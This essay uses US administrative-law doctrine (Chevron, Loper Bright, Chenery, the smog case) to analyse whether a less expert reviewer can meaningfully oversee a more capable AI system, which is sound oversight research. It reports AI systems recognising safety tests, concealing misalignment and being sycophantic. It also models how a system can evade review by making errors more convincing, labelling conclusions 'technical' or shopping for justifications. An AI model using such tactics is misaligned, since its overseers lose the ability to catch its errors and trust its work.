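# Can a less expert final reviewer meaningfully check a far more capable system's conclusions?

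## The problem of reviewing someone who knows more

A less expert reviewer decides whether to accept conclusions reached by someone who understands the subject better. American courts have reviewed expert government agencies this way for more than a century, and people who rely on advanced AI systems are now in a similar position. The reviewer usually holds a veto, which lets it reject a conclusion but not replace it. It is much less clear whether such a reviewer rejects wrong conclusions more often than right ones.

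A dispute over smog shows the difficulty. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened the limit for ground-level ozone from 75 to 70 parts per billion. Wind carries pollution across state borders, and the Clean Air Act's "good neighbor" clause requires each state to prevent emissions that contribute significantly to its neighbors' failure to meet the limit. EPA found that 23 states had not submitted adequate plans, and it wrote one federal plan for all of them. Its staff calculated the cost of each pollution control per ton of nitrogen oxides removed, predicted how much emissions would fall in each upwind state if plants there adopted it, and modelled how much that would reduce ozone downwind. They set the required controls at the "knee in the curve", the point past which more spending would improve the air very little.

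Courts then suspended EPA's rejections of individual state plans, until the federal plan no longer applied to 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions EPA had planned to address. The remaining states and several industries asked whether the knee in the cost curve was still in the same place. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan for those challengers because they would probably win their case. The majority did not find that the knee had moved. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that there might be some reason the number of states made no difference, but that EPA had not given one in the final rule. He added that "we do not profess answers" about the technical passages that the two sides of the Court read differently.

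Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the objection probably had no merit. She read EPA as having derived its limits from nationwide data about each industry, so a given factory would face the same limit however many states took part. According to Harvard Law School's litigation timeline, *Air Transport Rules* (2026), an appeals court returned the record to the agency in September 2024 for a fuller reply. EPA likewise answered that "it would not matter if there were one state or 50 states", as Reilly (2024) reported in *EPA seeks to buttress smog control plan defense*. A new administration announced in March 2025 that it would roll the plan back, and in April the appeals court put the case on hold without ruling on the point. The justices had read more than 400 pages of briefs and deliberated for months, but they rejected EPA's conclusion without establishing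 whether it was wrong.

### Agencies, courts and the Act of 1946

An agency is a body that Congress creates to carry out a statute. As the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains, agencies issue binding rules, decide individual cases and bring enforcement actions against people who break the law. Specialists do most of this work. People and companies affected by a decision can challenge it in federal court, where generalist judges decide whether it stands.

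*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the arrangement to 1887, when Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission because neither legislatures nor judges could work out what a "just and reasonable" railroad rate was. The courts resisted at first. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never clearly given the commission power to set future rates, so Congress had to grant that power in new statutes in 1906 and 1910. After that, judges would not question the wisdom of a commission order unless it was so arbitrary as to be invalid, but they would examine the record to see whether the commission had enough evidence and had treated the parties fairly.

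Congress wrote a version of this bargain into the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, after the New Deal had produced more than 20 new agencies in two years. The Congressional Research Service describes the Act as the first attempt to systematize what agencies do across the government. Its central instruction to judges is now section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code (2011). A court must set aside agency action that it finds "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", as well as action that violates the Constitution, exceeds the agency's statutory powers or skips a required procedure. The court must review the "whole record", which in practice means the material the agency had when it decided.

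The most important test in a technical dispute is arbitrariness review, named for the words "arbitrary" and "capricious". The Clean Air Act uses the same words, so the justices in the smog case applied the same test. Agency action passes if it is "reasonable and reasonably explained". The agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made, and it may not ignore an important aspect of the problem. The court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's, so a judge who suspects that EPA picked the second-best pollution control cannot reject it for that reason.

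That restraint reflects a real gap in knowledge. Congress hands a subject to an agency largely because the subject is hard, so judges review agencies on the questions where a general education helps least. Agencies also have large staffs and computer models, while courts are small. Caputo repeats a remark that Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly made in 1984, during deliberations over a case about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In a 2006 climate case, a lawyer corrected Justice Antonin Scalia for confusing the stratosphere with the troposphere, and Scalia replied that he had already told him he was not a scientist. Reilly and King (2024) recall that exchange in *Post-Chevron era tests courts’ readiness to tackle science* because the first published version of the smog opinion repeatedly confused nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, with nitrous oxide, which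 is laughing gas. The Court soon issued a correction. The mistake did not affect the reasoning, since the majority's complaint about a missing explanation required little chemistry and holds or fails whichever gas is at issue.

### The same problem with AI

Suppose an AI company must decide how capable a model may become before it needs a comprehensive safety evaluation. The answer depends on biology, cybersecurity, the behavior of earlier models and much else. Caputo (2025) suggests in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that an AI system could do the research and propose the threshold, while an accountable human decides whether to accept it. That human would be in roughly the same position as the justices, with the final say over the conclusion of a more capable system, which in this case is a machine.

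Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and whether that supervision will keep working as the gap widens. The problem arises both when developers build a system and when people use it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually shape a system's behavior. Human raters and other AI models evaluate its outputs against written specifications, and developers then refine the system so that its outputs fit them better. In this process, a rater who cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one will reward both.

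### What makes review meaningful

A reviewer can err by approving a wrong conclusion (a false approval) or refusing a right one (a false veto). Review is meaningful if the reviewer refuses wrong conclusions more often than right ones, or if the prospect of review leads the system to do better work. It is rubber-stamping if the reviewer would have approved the conclusion whether it was right or wrong.

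Suppose a system produces 10,000 conclusions, of which 9,000 are right and 1,000 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The reviewer removes 600 wrong conclusions and 450 right ones, leaving 8,950 approvals, of which 400 are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to about 4.5%, even though the reviewer missed 40% of the wrong conclusions. A reviewer who instead rejected 5% of all conclusions at random would remove 50 wrong ones and 450 right ones. Of the 9,500 approved, 950 would be wrong, so the error rate would still be 10%.

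| Reviewer | Wrong conclusions refused (of 1,000) | Right conclusions refused (of 9,000) | Approval rate | Wrong among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 60% of wrong, 5% of right | 600 | 450 | 89.5% | 4.5% |
| Refuses 5% at random | 50 | 450 | 95% | 10% |
| Refuses 10.5% at random | 105 | 945 | 89.5% | 10% |

Let *w* be the share of conclusions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong conclusions that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right conclusions that the reviewer rejects. The share of error among approved conclusions is then *w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)], which is smaller than *w* exactly when *c* is larger than *f*. A reviewer who can't produce the right answer, or even recognize it reliably, can therefore still reduce the share of error by using any test that wrong conclusions fail more often than right ones.

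The last row of the table shows why an approval rate alone does not measure how well review works. A reviewer who refuses 10.5% of conclusions at random approves exactly as many as the discerning reviewer but leaves the share of errors unchanged. A high rate may mean that the reviewer is not checking or that the system is good. It may also mean that review is working, because the system's makers may check their work harder if they know that the discerning reviewer will catch most errors. If this raises the share of right conclusions from 90% to 97%, the same reviewer, reviewing in the same way, approves about 93% instead of 89.5%, and only 1.3% of the approved conclusions are wrong. Counting how often courts uphold agencies, or how often people accept an AI system's output, therefore cannot settle whether anyone is really reviewing. That requires knowing which conclusions were wrong, and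 a weaker reviewer usually does not know.

False vetoes deserve as much attention as false approvals, particularly when the system is very good. If 99% of its conclusions are right, the discerning reviewer refuses 60 wrong ones and 495 right ones out of 10,000. The error rate among approvals drops from 1% to about 0.4%, but nearly nine refusals in ten are mistakes. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the smog case, a false veto would have left downwind states with dirtier air, while a false approval would have forced industries to spend money they could never recover. The challengers put that sum at hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions.

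### What administrative law offers

A reviewer who knows less than the expert would have much less to worry about if both wanted the same thing. A judge would only need to catch a faithful agency's occasional mistakes. Caputo's 2025 argument depends on two conditions together. Agencies know more than the legislatures and courts above them, and their aims may drift from their public purpose, because a regulated industry captures them or because of internal pressures. He sees both conditions in advanced AI. Administrative law has long tried to keep the benefit of expertise without losing control of the experts, and he thinks people who delegate decisions to AI systems can borrow from it.

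Some of what he would borrow limits how much people delegate. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and people could likewise delegate to AI systems for limited purposes and under clear guidance. He would leave matters such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI to humans, or to AI systems under close human instruction. This is in slight tension with his suggestion that an AI system might propose evaluation thresholds, unless human sign-off counts as close instruction, and sign-off helps only to the extent that the person can tell when to refuse. He would also require AI systems to consider and answer public comments, as agencies do when they make rules.

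Caputo's most useful claim for a reviewer who knows less is that process can partly substitute for understanding. A court that cannot judge whether an agency's decision is correct can still check that the agency gave reasons, considered the whole record and offered its true reasons instead of ones made up afterwards. Caputo proposes similar demands for AI systems, and says they would help people understand a decision or at least give a "partial guarantee" that the system made it in a pro-social way.

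How good that guarantee is depends on the two error rates. A demand for reasons helps if wrong conclusions come with bad or missing reasons more often than right ones do. That is plausible, since someone who has skipped a step will often have trouble explaining it, but it is not guaranteed. A skilled writer can supply a thorough file for a bad decision, and the file for a sound decision can have a gap, which is roughly what Barrett thought had happened to the smog plan. Caputo concedes in his 2026 history that the early railroad cases let courts ensure that agencies gave reasons but not that the reasons were good. He also describes the burden of adding one demand to another. EPA recently took three years to change a single number, its standard for fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments and publish a 200-page preamble where the statute asks for a "concise" statement.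 The 2025 paper is, as its author says, a sketch. It contains no formal rules for deciding what to delegate, and he expects many parts of administrative law not to fit AI at all.

### Where AI systems differ from agencies

Agencies and AI systems both have superior knowledge and doubtful aims. Both can also answer a demand for reasons with more text than the reviewer can read, and adapt to whatever the reviewer has accepted before. But agencies are slow, consist of people, and are legally accountable. EPA proposed the smog plan in April 2022 and was still explaining it in December 2024. An AI system can produce conclusions far faster than any reviewer can read them, so a form of review that takes a court months per decision cannot be applied to AI unchanged.

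The people in an agency have careers and reputations to protect, a court can order them to act, and a president can dismiss them. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, that includes the heads of agencies that Congress had tried to shield from dismissal. An AI system has no comparable stake. As Kolt and colleagues note, AI systems are not currently legal actors with duties of their own, so any penalty has to fall on the people who build or use them.

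In other respects the reviewer of an AI system is better off than a judge, partly because it can run the system again. The smog case depended on whether EPA would have chosen the same controls for fewer states, and at oral argument the government's lawyer could not say for certain that it would. A reviewer with the same doubt about an AI system's plan could remove 12 states from the question, ask again from scratch and compare the answers. But a system with a mistaken assumption may repeat it every time. Tests on questions with known answers are more useful because they let the reviewer measure both error rates, which courts can hardly ever do for agencies.

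Researchers can also look inside an AI system to some extent. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal computations represent, and chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. Caputo thinks such methods could eventually give a fuller guarantee than any court gets from human officials, whose thinking nobody can inspect directly. But Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recognized that they were undergoing safety tests, and other work in which systems at times concealed their misalignment. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how a system behaves elsewhere.

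The most dangerous difference for the reviewer is that developers can train an AI system on the reviewer's own judgments. Agencies also learn what courts will accept, but slowly, through lawyers and lost cases, and much of what they learn goes into defensive paperwork. Training can push a system directly toward whatever wins approval. This improves the system if the reviewer's judgments are sound, but if they have blind spots, it rewards conclusions whose errors the reviewer would miss. Kolt and colleagues list sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, among the failings that current methods have not removed. In the earlier example, suppose that training leaves the system as error-prone as before but makes its errors more convincing, so that the discerning reviewer catches 20% of them instead of 60%. The approval rate rises from 89.5% to 93.5%, and the share of error among approved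 conclusions nearly doubles, to 8.6%. The reviewer could not tell from its approvals alone whether this had happened or the system had improved, because the approval rate also rose to about 93% when the system's makers improved its work in expectation of review, with an error share of 1.3%.

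## Which questions the reviewer decides and which it leaves to the expert

A reviewer who knows less than the expert can divide a conclusion into questions, decide the ones that need no special knowledge, and defer on the others. American courts learned to do this with railroad rates, deciding questions of legal power themselves and leaving the wisdom of a rate to the Interstate Commerce Commission. By the 1930s they were treating other agencies in much the same way. Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts often accepted an agency's findings of fact as final if the agency had held a fair hearing and had evidence for them, but decided for themselves what a statute meant.

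One case could raise both kinds of question. In 1941 the Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision that a coal-burning railroad, which had arrangements with several mines, was not a coal "producer" under a 1937 statute. The justices left that decision alone because Congress had specifically given it to the agency. But they decided for themselves whether another phrase in the statute, "other disposal" of coal, covered a deal in which nobody transferred title.

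A weaker reviewer should not simply answer every question again, because it would refuse too many right conclusions. Suppose the 10,000 conclusions in the earlier example, of which 1,000 are wrong, all answer yes-or-no questions. The reviewer answers each question itself, gets 60% of them right, and refuses every conclusion that differs from its own answer. If its mistakes are unrelated to the system's, it catches 600 wrong conclusions, as many as the discerning reviewer caught, but it also refuses 3,600 right ones instead of 450. The same method refuses far fewer right conclusions on questions that the reviewer understands as well as the system does.

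### Chevron and the meaning of "source"

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make states that had not met national air quality standards require permits, on strict conditions, for "new or modified major stationary sources" of pollution. Congress did not settle whether a "source" was a whole plant or each polluting piece of equipment inside it. Suppose a factory installs a boiler that emits 150 tons of pollution a year and shuts down a furnace that emitted 160. If each piece of equipment is a source, the boiler needs a permit. If the whole plant is the source, as though it sat under a single bubble, its emissions have fallen by 10 tons and the owner needs no permit.

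EPA gave both answers within 14 months. In August 1980, relying heavily on two appeals court decisions, it required a permit whenever emissions from either the plant or one of its components would rise significantly. A new administration ordered a review of regulatory burdens in 1981, and that October EPA let states treat the whole plant as the source. It said that the older definition discouraged companies from replacing dirty equipment and that a single definition would simplify its rules. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. The appeals court struck down the new definition because it considered treating the whole plant as the source suitable for programs meant to maintain air quality but not for programs meant to improve it.

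In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), the six participating U.S. Supreme Court justices unanimously reversed that decision. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a court reviewing an agency's reading of a statute it administers must first use the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to determine whether Congress has directly addressed the precise issue. If Congress has, its answer binds both court and agency. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court asks only whether the agency's reading is permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. Stevens found no sign that Congress had decided what counted as a source, and he thought EPA's definition was a reasonable compromise between clean air and economic growth.

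This was the case behind Stevens's reported remark that he went with the agency when he got confused. Other accounts of the deliberations make the remark plausible. *The Story of Chevron* (Merrill, 2014) uses Justice Harry Blackmun's papers to show that the Court was closely divided at first, and that Stevens won the others over while hardly anyone paid attention to his new test. *Environmental Law in the Supreme Court* (Percival, 2005) draws on the same papers and finds that the justices often failed to grasp the details of environmental statutes.

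A reviewer who always went with the expert when confused would be rubber-stamping, because hard material is confusing whether the conclusion is right or wrong. But under the published opinion, the agency must still offer a reasonable reading, and Stevens noted that EPA had considered the matter in detail. He justified deference on grounds of both expertise and political accountability, since "Judges are not experts in the field" and agencies answer to a president, who answers to voters. He needed both grounds because EPA had changed its answer after an election rather than a discovery about emissions, so expertise alone could not explain why judges should accept the 1981 answer over the 1980 one.

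### What Loper Bright took back

For forty years courts used *Chevron*'s two-step test to uphold agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In the dispute that ended this practice, the National Marine Fisheries Service had required some herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch. Two appeals courts applied *Chevron* and accepted the agency's view that the statute allowed this. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and sent both cases back without deciding whether the rule was lawful.

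Roberts relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which instructs the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". He rejected the idea that Congress hands a question to an agency whenever it writes an unclear sentence, because Congress may not have noticed the problem. Judges interpret unclear statutes all the time in cases that involve no agency, and there they look for the best reading instead of accepting any tolerable one. He did not regard the agency as the expert on this kind of question, writing that agencies "have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities" and that courts do.

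The decision changed who settles the meaning of a statute but left deference on facts and policy in place. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to adopt "appropriate" or "reasonable" rules.

| Question | Who answers it after *Loper Bright* | What the court does |
|---|---|---|
| What does the statute mean? | The court | Uses its own judgment, with the agency's view as guidance |
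| Has Congress given the agency discretion, and how much? | The court | Fixes the boundaries |
| What are the facts? | The agency | Checks that the evidence supports the findings |
| What is the best policy within those boundaries? | The agency | Checks that the agency reasoned its way to the choice |

Even on legal questions, judges may give weight to an agency's opinion if it is persuasive. Roberts took the test for persuasiveness from a 1944 case, in which the Court looked at how thoroughly the agency had considered the question, whether its reasoning was valid and whether it had been consistent. A generalist can judge thoroughness and consistency fairly well without knowing the subject, but a thorough and consistent agency can still be wrong.

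### How closely to look at the expert's part

A court that leaves a technical question to an agency still has to decide how closely to examine the agency's answer. The best-known argument about this was between David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, two judges on the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The court upheld EPA's rule phasing lead out of gasoline, although the science of low-level lead exposure was unsettled. Both judges voted to uphold the rule but wrote separate opinions about how judges should decide such cases.

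Bazelon thought that judges without technical training were dangerously unreliable when they weighed scientific evidence themselves. He wanted them instead to make sure that the agency's procedure exposed its reasoning to scientists and the public, who could find the mistakes. Leventhal replied that Congress had given judges the job of reviewing the substance of agency decisions, if only modestly, and that they had to learn enough about the subject to tell whether the agency had reasoned rationally. He thought no review at all would be better than a ritual in which courts lent their authority to decisions they had not really examined.

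In the gasoline case, a judge following Bazelon would ask whether EPA had disclosed its studies and let the lead industry attack them. A judge following Leventhal would also read the studies, with help from the parties, and ask whether they could support the conclusion that lead in exhaust harms health. This extra review can catch a bad conclusion that the first judge would approve because the procedure was good, but a judge who misreads a study can also reject a good conclusion.

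The Supreme Court soon ruled out much of Bazelon's approach, in a case that grew out of a long campaign by the Natural Resources Defense Council to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider radioactive waste when it licensed reactors. *Retiring "No Look" Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science* (Elliott, 2021), written by a former law clerk to Bazelon, recounts the dispute. The commission had concluded that the most dangerous waste would have no significant effect on the environment. At first it relied on one employee, who was in charge of finding a permanent disposal method and testified that he expected the next plan to work, though several earlier ones had been abandoned. Bazelon's court found this inadequate and suggested ways for the commission to build a fuller record. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court read those suggestions as orders and unanimously reversed,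 holding that courts may not impose procedures beyond those required by statute or by the agency's own rules.

When the case came back, the D.C. Circuit rejected the commission's conclusion again, this time because the record did not support it. The Supreme Court reversed again in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science", and that in such cases a court "must generally be at its most deferential". It was unclear what judges reviewing frontier science could still do if they could neither add procedures nor look hard at the substance.

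Elliott argues that lower courts turned her remark into an excuse for "no look" review, in which a judge calls a subject scientific, cites the case and upholds the agency without answering the challenger. His main example is *Hayward v. Department of Labor* (2008). A widow sought compensation after her husband, who had been exposed to radiation at a Department of Energy site, died of cancer. The Labor Department had to decide whether the radiation had more likely than not caused it, and adopted the answer given by a computer program, which Elliott calls an early use of artificial intelligence. The husband's type of cancer was so rare that other causes were improbable, but the department refused to take this into account, and an appeals court upheld the refusal by citing *Baltimore Gas*. The department had made a finding about one man's illness rather than a prediction, and Elliott found nothing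 in the opinion to show that it had special expertise in radiation and cancer.

Elliott thinks the rule is backwards. When the science is unsettled, the evidence leaves more room for policy, so judges should demand better reasons for acting now instead of waiting. They can do this without deciding who is right about the science, by asking whether the agency considered the issue in depth, explained itself, had some respectable scientific support and wrote down its premises so others could revisit them later. Elliott also suspects that judges like deference because it spares them unpleasant work for the same salary, though he admits he can't prove it.

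Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, also prefers close review but disagrees with Elliott about what courts do. She finds that judges who cite *Baltimore Gas* usually still examine the agency's reasoning. When she wrote, the Supreme Court had last invoked that case's call for extra deference in 1989, in a dispute over an Army Corps of Engineers project, and even then the justices went carefully through the disputed studies. Hammond lists many recent lower court decisions that took the same approach, along with a 2023 ruling that gave the Corps "extreme deference" on its choice of models without showing how the Corps had answered EPA's criticisms. Elliott conceded in 2021 that courts applied the doctrine less often than they used to. Their evidence suggests that "no look" review was a real failing but not the normal practice, although neither author measured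 how often it happened. The Supreme Court has since renewed its call for deference. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?*, the Court stressed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that an agency's predictive or scientific judgments about a project's environmental effects deserve the highest deference.

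Hammond defends hard look review, the demanding form of arbitrariness review that the Court endorsed in *State Farm* the same year it decided *Baltimore Gas*. She argues that people who challenge an agency's science are often unhappy with its policy. A judge who asks why the agency trusted one study over another can test its reasoning without pretending that science settles the policy, and the judge's opinion then explains the dispute to Congress and the public in ordinary language. Hammond also cites research by Elizabeth Fisher, Pasky Pascual and Wendy Wagner on decades of litigation over EPA's air quality standards. They concluded that generalist courts, at their best, may make an agency's scientific work more rigorous by insisting that it set yardsticks for its own decisions, which the courts can then use to review it. That would make review meaningful even if judges rarely caught an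 error themselves. But the study covers one unusually heavily litigated program, and its conclusion is about courts at their best.

### Disputes over the label

Dividing the question works only if someone can tell which part is which. The justices in *Loper Bright* disagreed about this. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan described a case about when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the drug laws, and another about whether Washington State's western gray squirrels are a "distinct" population when they live apart from other squirrels but have similar genes. The majority would treat these as questions about the meaning of words, on which judges have the last say. Kagan thought they called for knowledge of chemistry and biology. She described a third dispute, over how many flights were consistent with restoring the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, as a policy trade-off. Roberts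 replied that courts had long handled technical statutes with help from the parties and the agency. That help may well be enough for the protein case, but it is less useful for the Grand Canyon, where a judge who knew more about the noise would still have to decide how much quiet is worth.

Keeping a question for the court can also lead to scientific mistakes. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court decided that the Clean Water Act covers only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to certain other waters. Hammond calls this hydrologically absurd because water also moves between wetlands and rivers underground. The justices were interpreting a statute, and Congress may draw a line that ignores groundwater. But if Congress meant to protect connected waters, judges who don't know how waters connect are likely to put the line in the wrong place.

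Labels matter even more when they determine how closely the reviewer looks. In 1995 Wagner coined the term "science charade" for an agency's practice of presenting a decision made on other grounds as though science had required it. Elliott argues that extra deference for science rewards this practice, because a policy choice disguised as a technical finding gets an easier review. The incentive has probably grown since 2024. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out that agencies have lost deference on law but kept it on facts, so they have more reason to describe their conclusions as technical. Its example is EPA's 2025 proposal to withdraw the agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. The proposal combined scientific claims with policy arguments and new readings of the statute.

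Suppose the discerning reviewer, who catches 60% of the wrong conclusions it examines, accepts anything labelled technical without examining it. If 500 of the 1,000 wrong conclusions carry the label, the reviewer examines the other 500 and catches 300. If the system learns to put the label on 800, the reviewer examines only 200 and catches 120. The reviewer still catches 60% of the wrong conclusions it examines, but it catches fewer in total because the system now controls which ones it examines.

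Challengers have the opposite incentive, and a dispute about lobster fishing shows how the same choice can be presented as science, policy or law. The fisheries service did not know how many endangered right whales were dying because of lobster gear, so it made cautious assumptions that favored the whales, then restricted the fishery. The service said this was an exercise of its expertise and cited *Baltimore Gas*. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit treated it largely as a legal question. The court held that the Endangered Species Act did not authorize a presumption in favor of the species, and wrote that a "scientific consultant" should not "pick whales over people". Hammond thinks the court was badly wrong, because Congress expected agencies to use both technical and policy judgment where data are missing, but she also thinks *Baltimore Gas* would have given the service too much deference.

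The court was right that the service's assumption contained a choice of values, because no study could determine whether wrongly restricting fishermen was worse than wrongly letting whales die. But that doesn't mean judges should make the choice. One could accept the court's observation and still agree with Hammond that Congress had left the choice to the agency.

A court should be as suspicious of the label "expert" as of the label "technical", and should have some reason to believe that an agency knows more before deferring to it for that reason. Elliott objects that courts presume people are experts because they work for the government, and may defer to an agency on science even when the agency's own scientists disagreed with its decision. The Harvard program would have judges ask whether an agency still employs the relevant specialists and whether it consulted them. In July 2025, EPA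 announced departures and cuts totaling almost 23% of its staff.

### What a non-expert can keep when the expert is an AI

Stevens gave two grounds for deference, expertise and accountability to voters, and only expertise applies to an AI system. Voters can punish a president for how EPA balances growth against clean air, but they can't hold an AI system accountable in this way. A person who accepts a system's answer about chemistry because it is better at chemistry has no similar reason to accept its answer about how much risk is worth taking.

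*Vermont Yankee* limits judges because Congress, not the courts, decides what procedures agencies must follow. A company or public body that uses an AI system can usually set the procedure itself, so it can still use Bazelon's method. It can require the system to disclose its sources or submit its reasoning to outside specialists before anyone considers the conclusion.

The reviewer can also check whether the system answered the question it was asked. In the nuclear waste cases, the commission had to predict what would happen to the waste, and O'Connor treated that as frontier science. Elliott replies that scientists had long understood the dangers of radiation, and that the real issue was whether the country could design and build a structure to isolate the waste for 10,000 years. Elliott's question still leaves out whether anyone would allow the structure to be built. Decades later the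 planned repository did not exist, largely because of local opposition. A judge who knew no physics could have seen that showing the waste can be stored safely does not show that it will be, especially after several failed plans. The commission's conclusion about the environment may still turn out to be right, since Elliott knew of no significant release of spent fuel by 2021, but its reasoning relied on a repository that nobody had built.

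The same substitution could occur in the earlier example, where an AI system proposes when a new model needs a comprehensive safety evaluation. The company might ask at what capability level a model could help an amateur cause serious harm. The system might instead find the level at which past models began to fail safety tests, because it has data on that. Even a flawless analysis would then answer a different question. A reviewer can notice this by comparing the two questions in plain language.

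The reviewer can also decide whether the system stayed within the limits of its task. If the company told it to use only public data and to recommend a threshold without putting it into effect, the reviewer needs a reliable account of what the system did, but little knowledge of biology or cybersecurity, to judge whether it obeyed. People will dispute what an instruction meant, as they do with statutes. *Loper Bright* offers a better default here than *Chevron*, because the person who wrote the instruction can often say what it meant, while a court can't ask the Congress of 1977 what it meant by "source". But the reviewer may still need expert help with some terms, as Kagan's squirrel example shows. If the company asked for a threshold for "dangerous" models, the system may need to explain what each possible meaning would imply before the reviewer chooses one.

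The reviewer can also keep control of value judgments by asking for options instead of a single answer. Elliott describes a version of this in air pollution law, where a committee of scientists identifies a range of scientifically defensible standards and EPA's political leaders then choose within the range or overrule it. An AI system might report that one threshold would miss 1 dangerous model in 100 and require 40 evaluations a year, while another would miss 1 in 20 and require 10. A reviewer who cannot check those estimates can still decide whether the extra safety is worth 30 more evaluations a year.

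This protects the reviewer's choice only if the estimates do not already include a choice made by someone else. In the lobster case, the service introduced its caution about whales through an assumption about missing data, before anyone compared policies. A reviewer of an AI system can ask it to repeat the analysis with a neutral assumption, or with one that leans the other way. If the recommendation changes, a person should decide which assumption to use. Caputo hopes AI tools will help overseers by identifying the assumptions behind expert conclusions, though he says such tools would need testing in each field. If the system under review also lists the assumptions, it has the same power as an agency that chooses what to call science, because it can leave out the assumption that matters most.

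## A fixed record and the real reasons for the decision

If a reviewer finds a weak assumption behind a conclusion, the system can offer a different justification. American courts restrict government agencies from doing the same. An agency must settle its reasons and evidence before review begins, and judges look only at that material. They refuse to uphold a decision on a justification the agency's lawyers think of later.

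The restriction matters because a clever party can find several justifications for almost any conclusion. Suppose a reviewer accepts a single justification 20% of the time when the conclusion is wrong and 70% of the time when it is right. Of the 10,000 conclusions in the earlier example, the reviewer approves 200 wrong ones and 6,300 right ones, so 3.1% of approvals are wrong. Now suppose the system can try up to five justifications for each conclusion, and the reviewer's reactions to them are independent. The chance that the reviewer accepts at least one justification for a wrong conclusion is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The reviewer then approves about 672 wrong conclusions, and 7% of approvals are wrong.

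Holding the system to one justification also makes the reviewer reject 2,700 correct conclusions instead of about 22. Courts limit the harm from such rejections by letting the agency decide again, as happened in the case the rule is named after.

### Chenery and the agency's own reasons

In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned utilities in thirteen states, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve its reorganization. While the Commission considered a series of plans, the company's managers openly bought 12,407 preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission accepted that the managers had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but ruled that managers must not trade in their company's shares during a reorganization. It made them surrender the shares at cost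 plus 4% interest.

The Securities and Exchange Commission said that its order only applied principles that courts had already established. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter found no such principle. The Commission's lawyers defended the order on another ground, arguing that the Commission knew from long experience how much control managers have over the timing and terms of a reorganization. Frankfurter thought that Congress had given the Commission enough power to act on such concerns, but the Commission had not relied on them when it made its decision. He wrote that its action had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

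Frankfurter acknowledged that an appeals court will uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. He treated agencies differently because Congress had given them policy choices that judges may not make. The rule therefore stops an agency from defending in court a choice it never made, and stops a sympathetic judge from making that choice for the agency.

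The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time basing it on the managers' power. It explained that managers could influence the share price through their business decisions and would be tempted to encourage the public to sell at low prices, and that it would be hard to prove afterwards whether they had done so. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this order in 1947. Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented the first time, wrote for the Court that an agency must explain its reasons clearly enough that judges do not have to guess them.

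Two dissenters thought the exercise had achieved little, though for opposite reasons. Justice Hugo Black, who would have upheld the first order, had predicted in 1943 that the Commission would only have to "use more words". Justice Robert Jackson, who would have struck down the second, complained that the Court was deferring to experience "in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted". The managers lost both times before the Commission, and the reason that finally prevailed was close to the one the lawyers had offered in 1942. But the commissioners had now adopted it themselves and explained it in detail, so later companies and courts could hold them to it. This commitment was limited, because the Commission declined to make its reasoning a general rule. Neither decision established that worries about managers' power had originally motivated the commissioners.

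### The material behind the reasons

An agency that must stand by its original reasons can still choose favorable evidence for them once it knows what the challengers will say. The Supreme Court addressed this in a case about a six-lane highway through a Memphis park. Federal law barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding a road through a public park if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary approved the route, which would destroy 26 acres of the park, without stating why no other route would do. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government submitted affidavits written for the lawsuit to show that he had made the decision himself and had good grounds for it.

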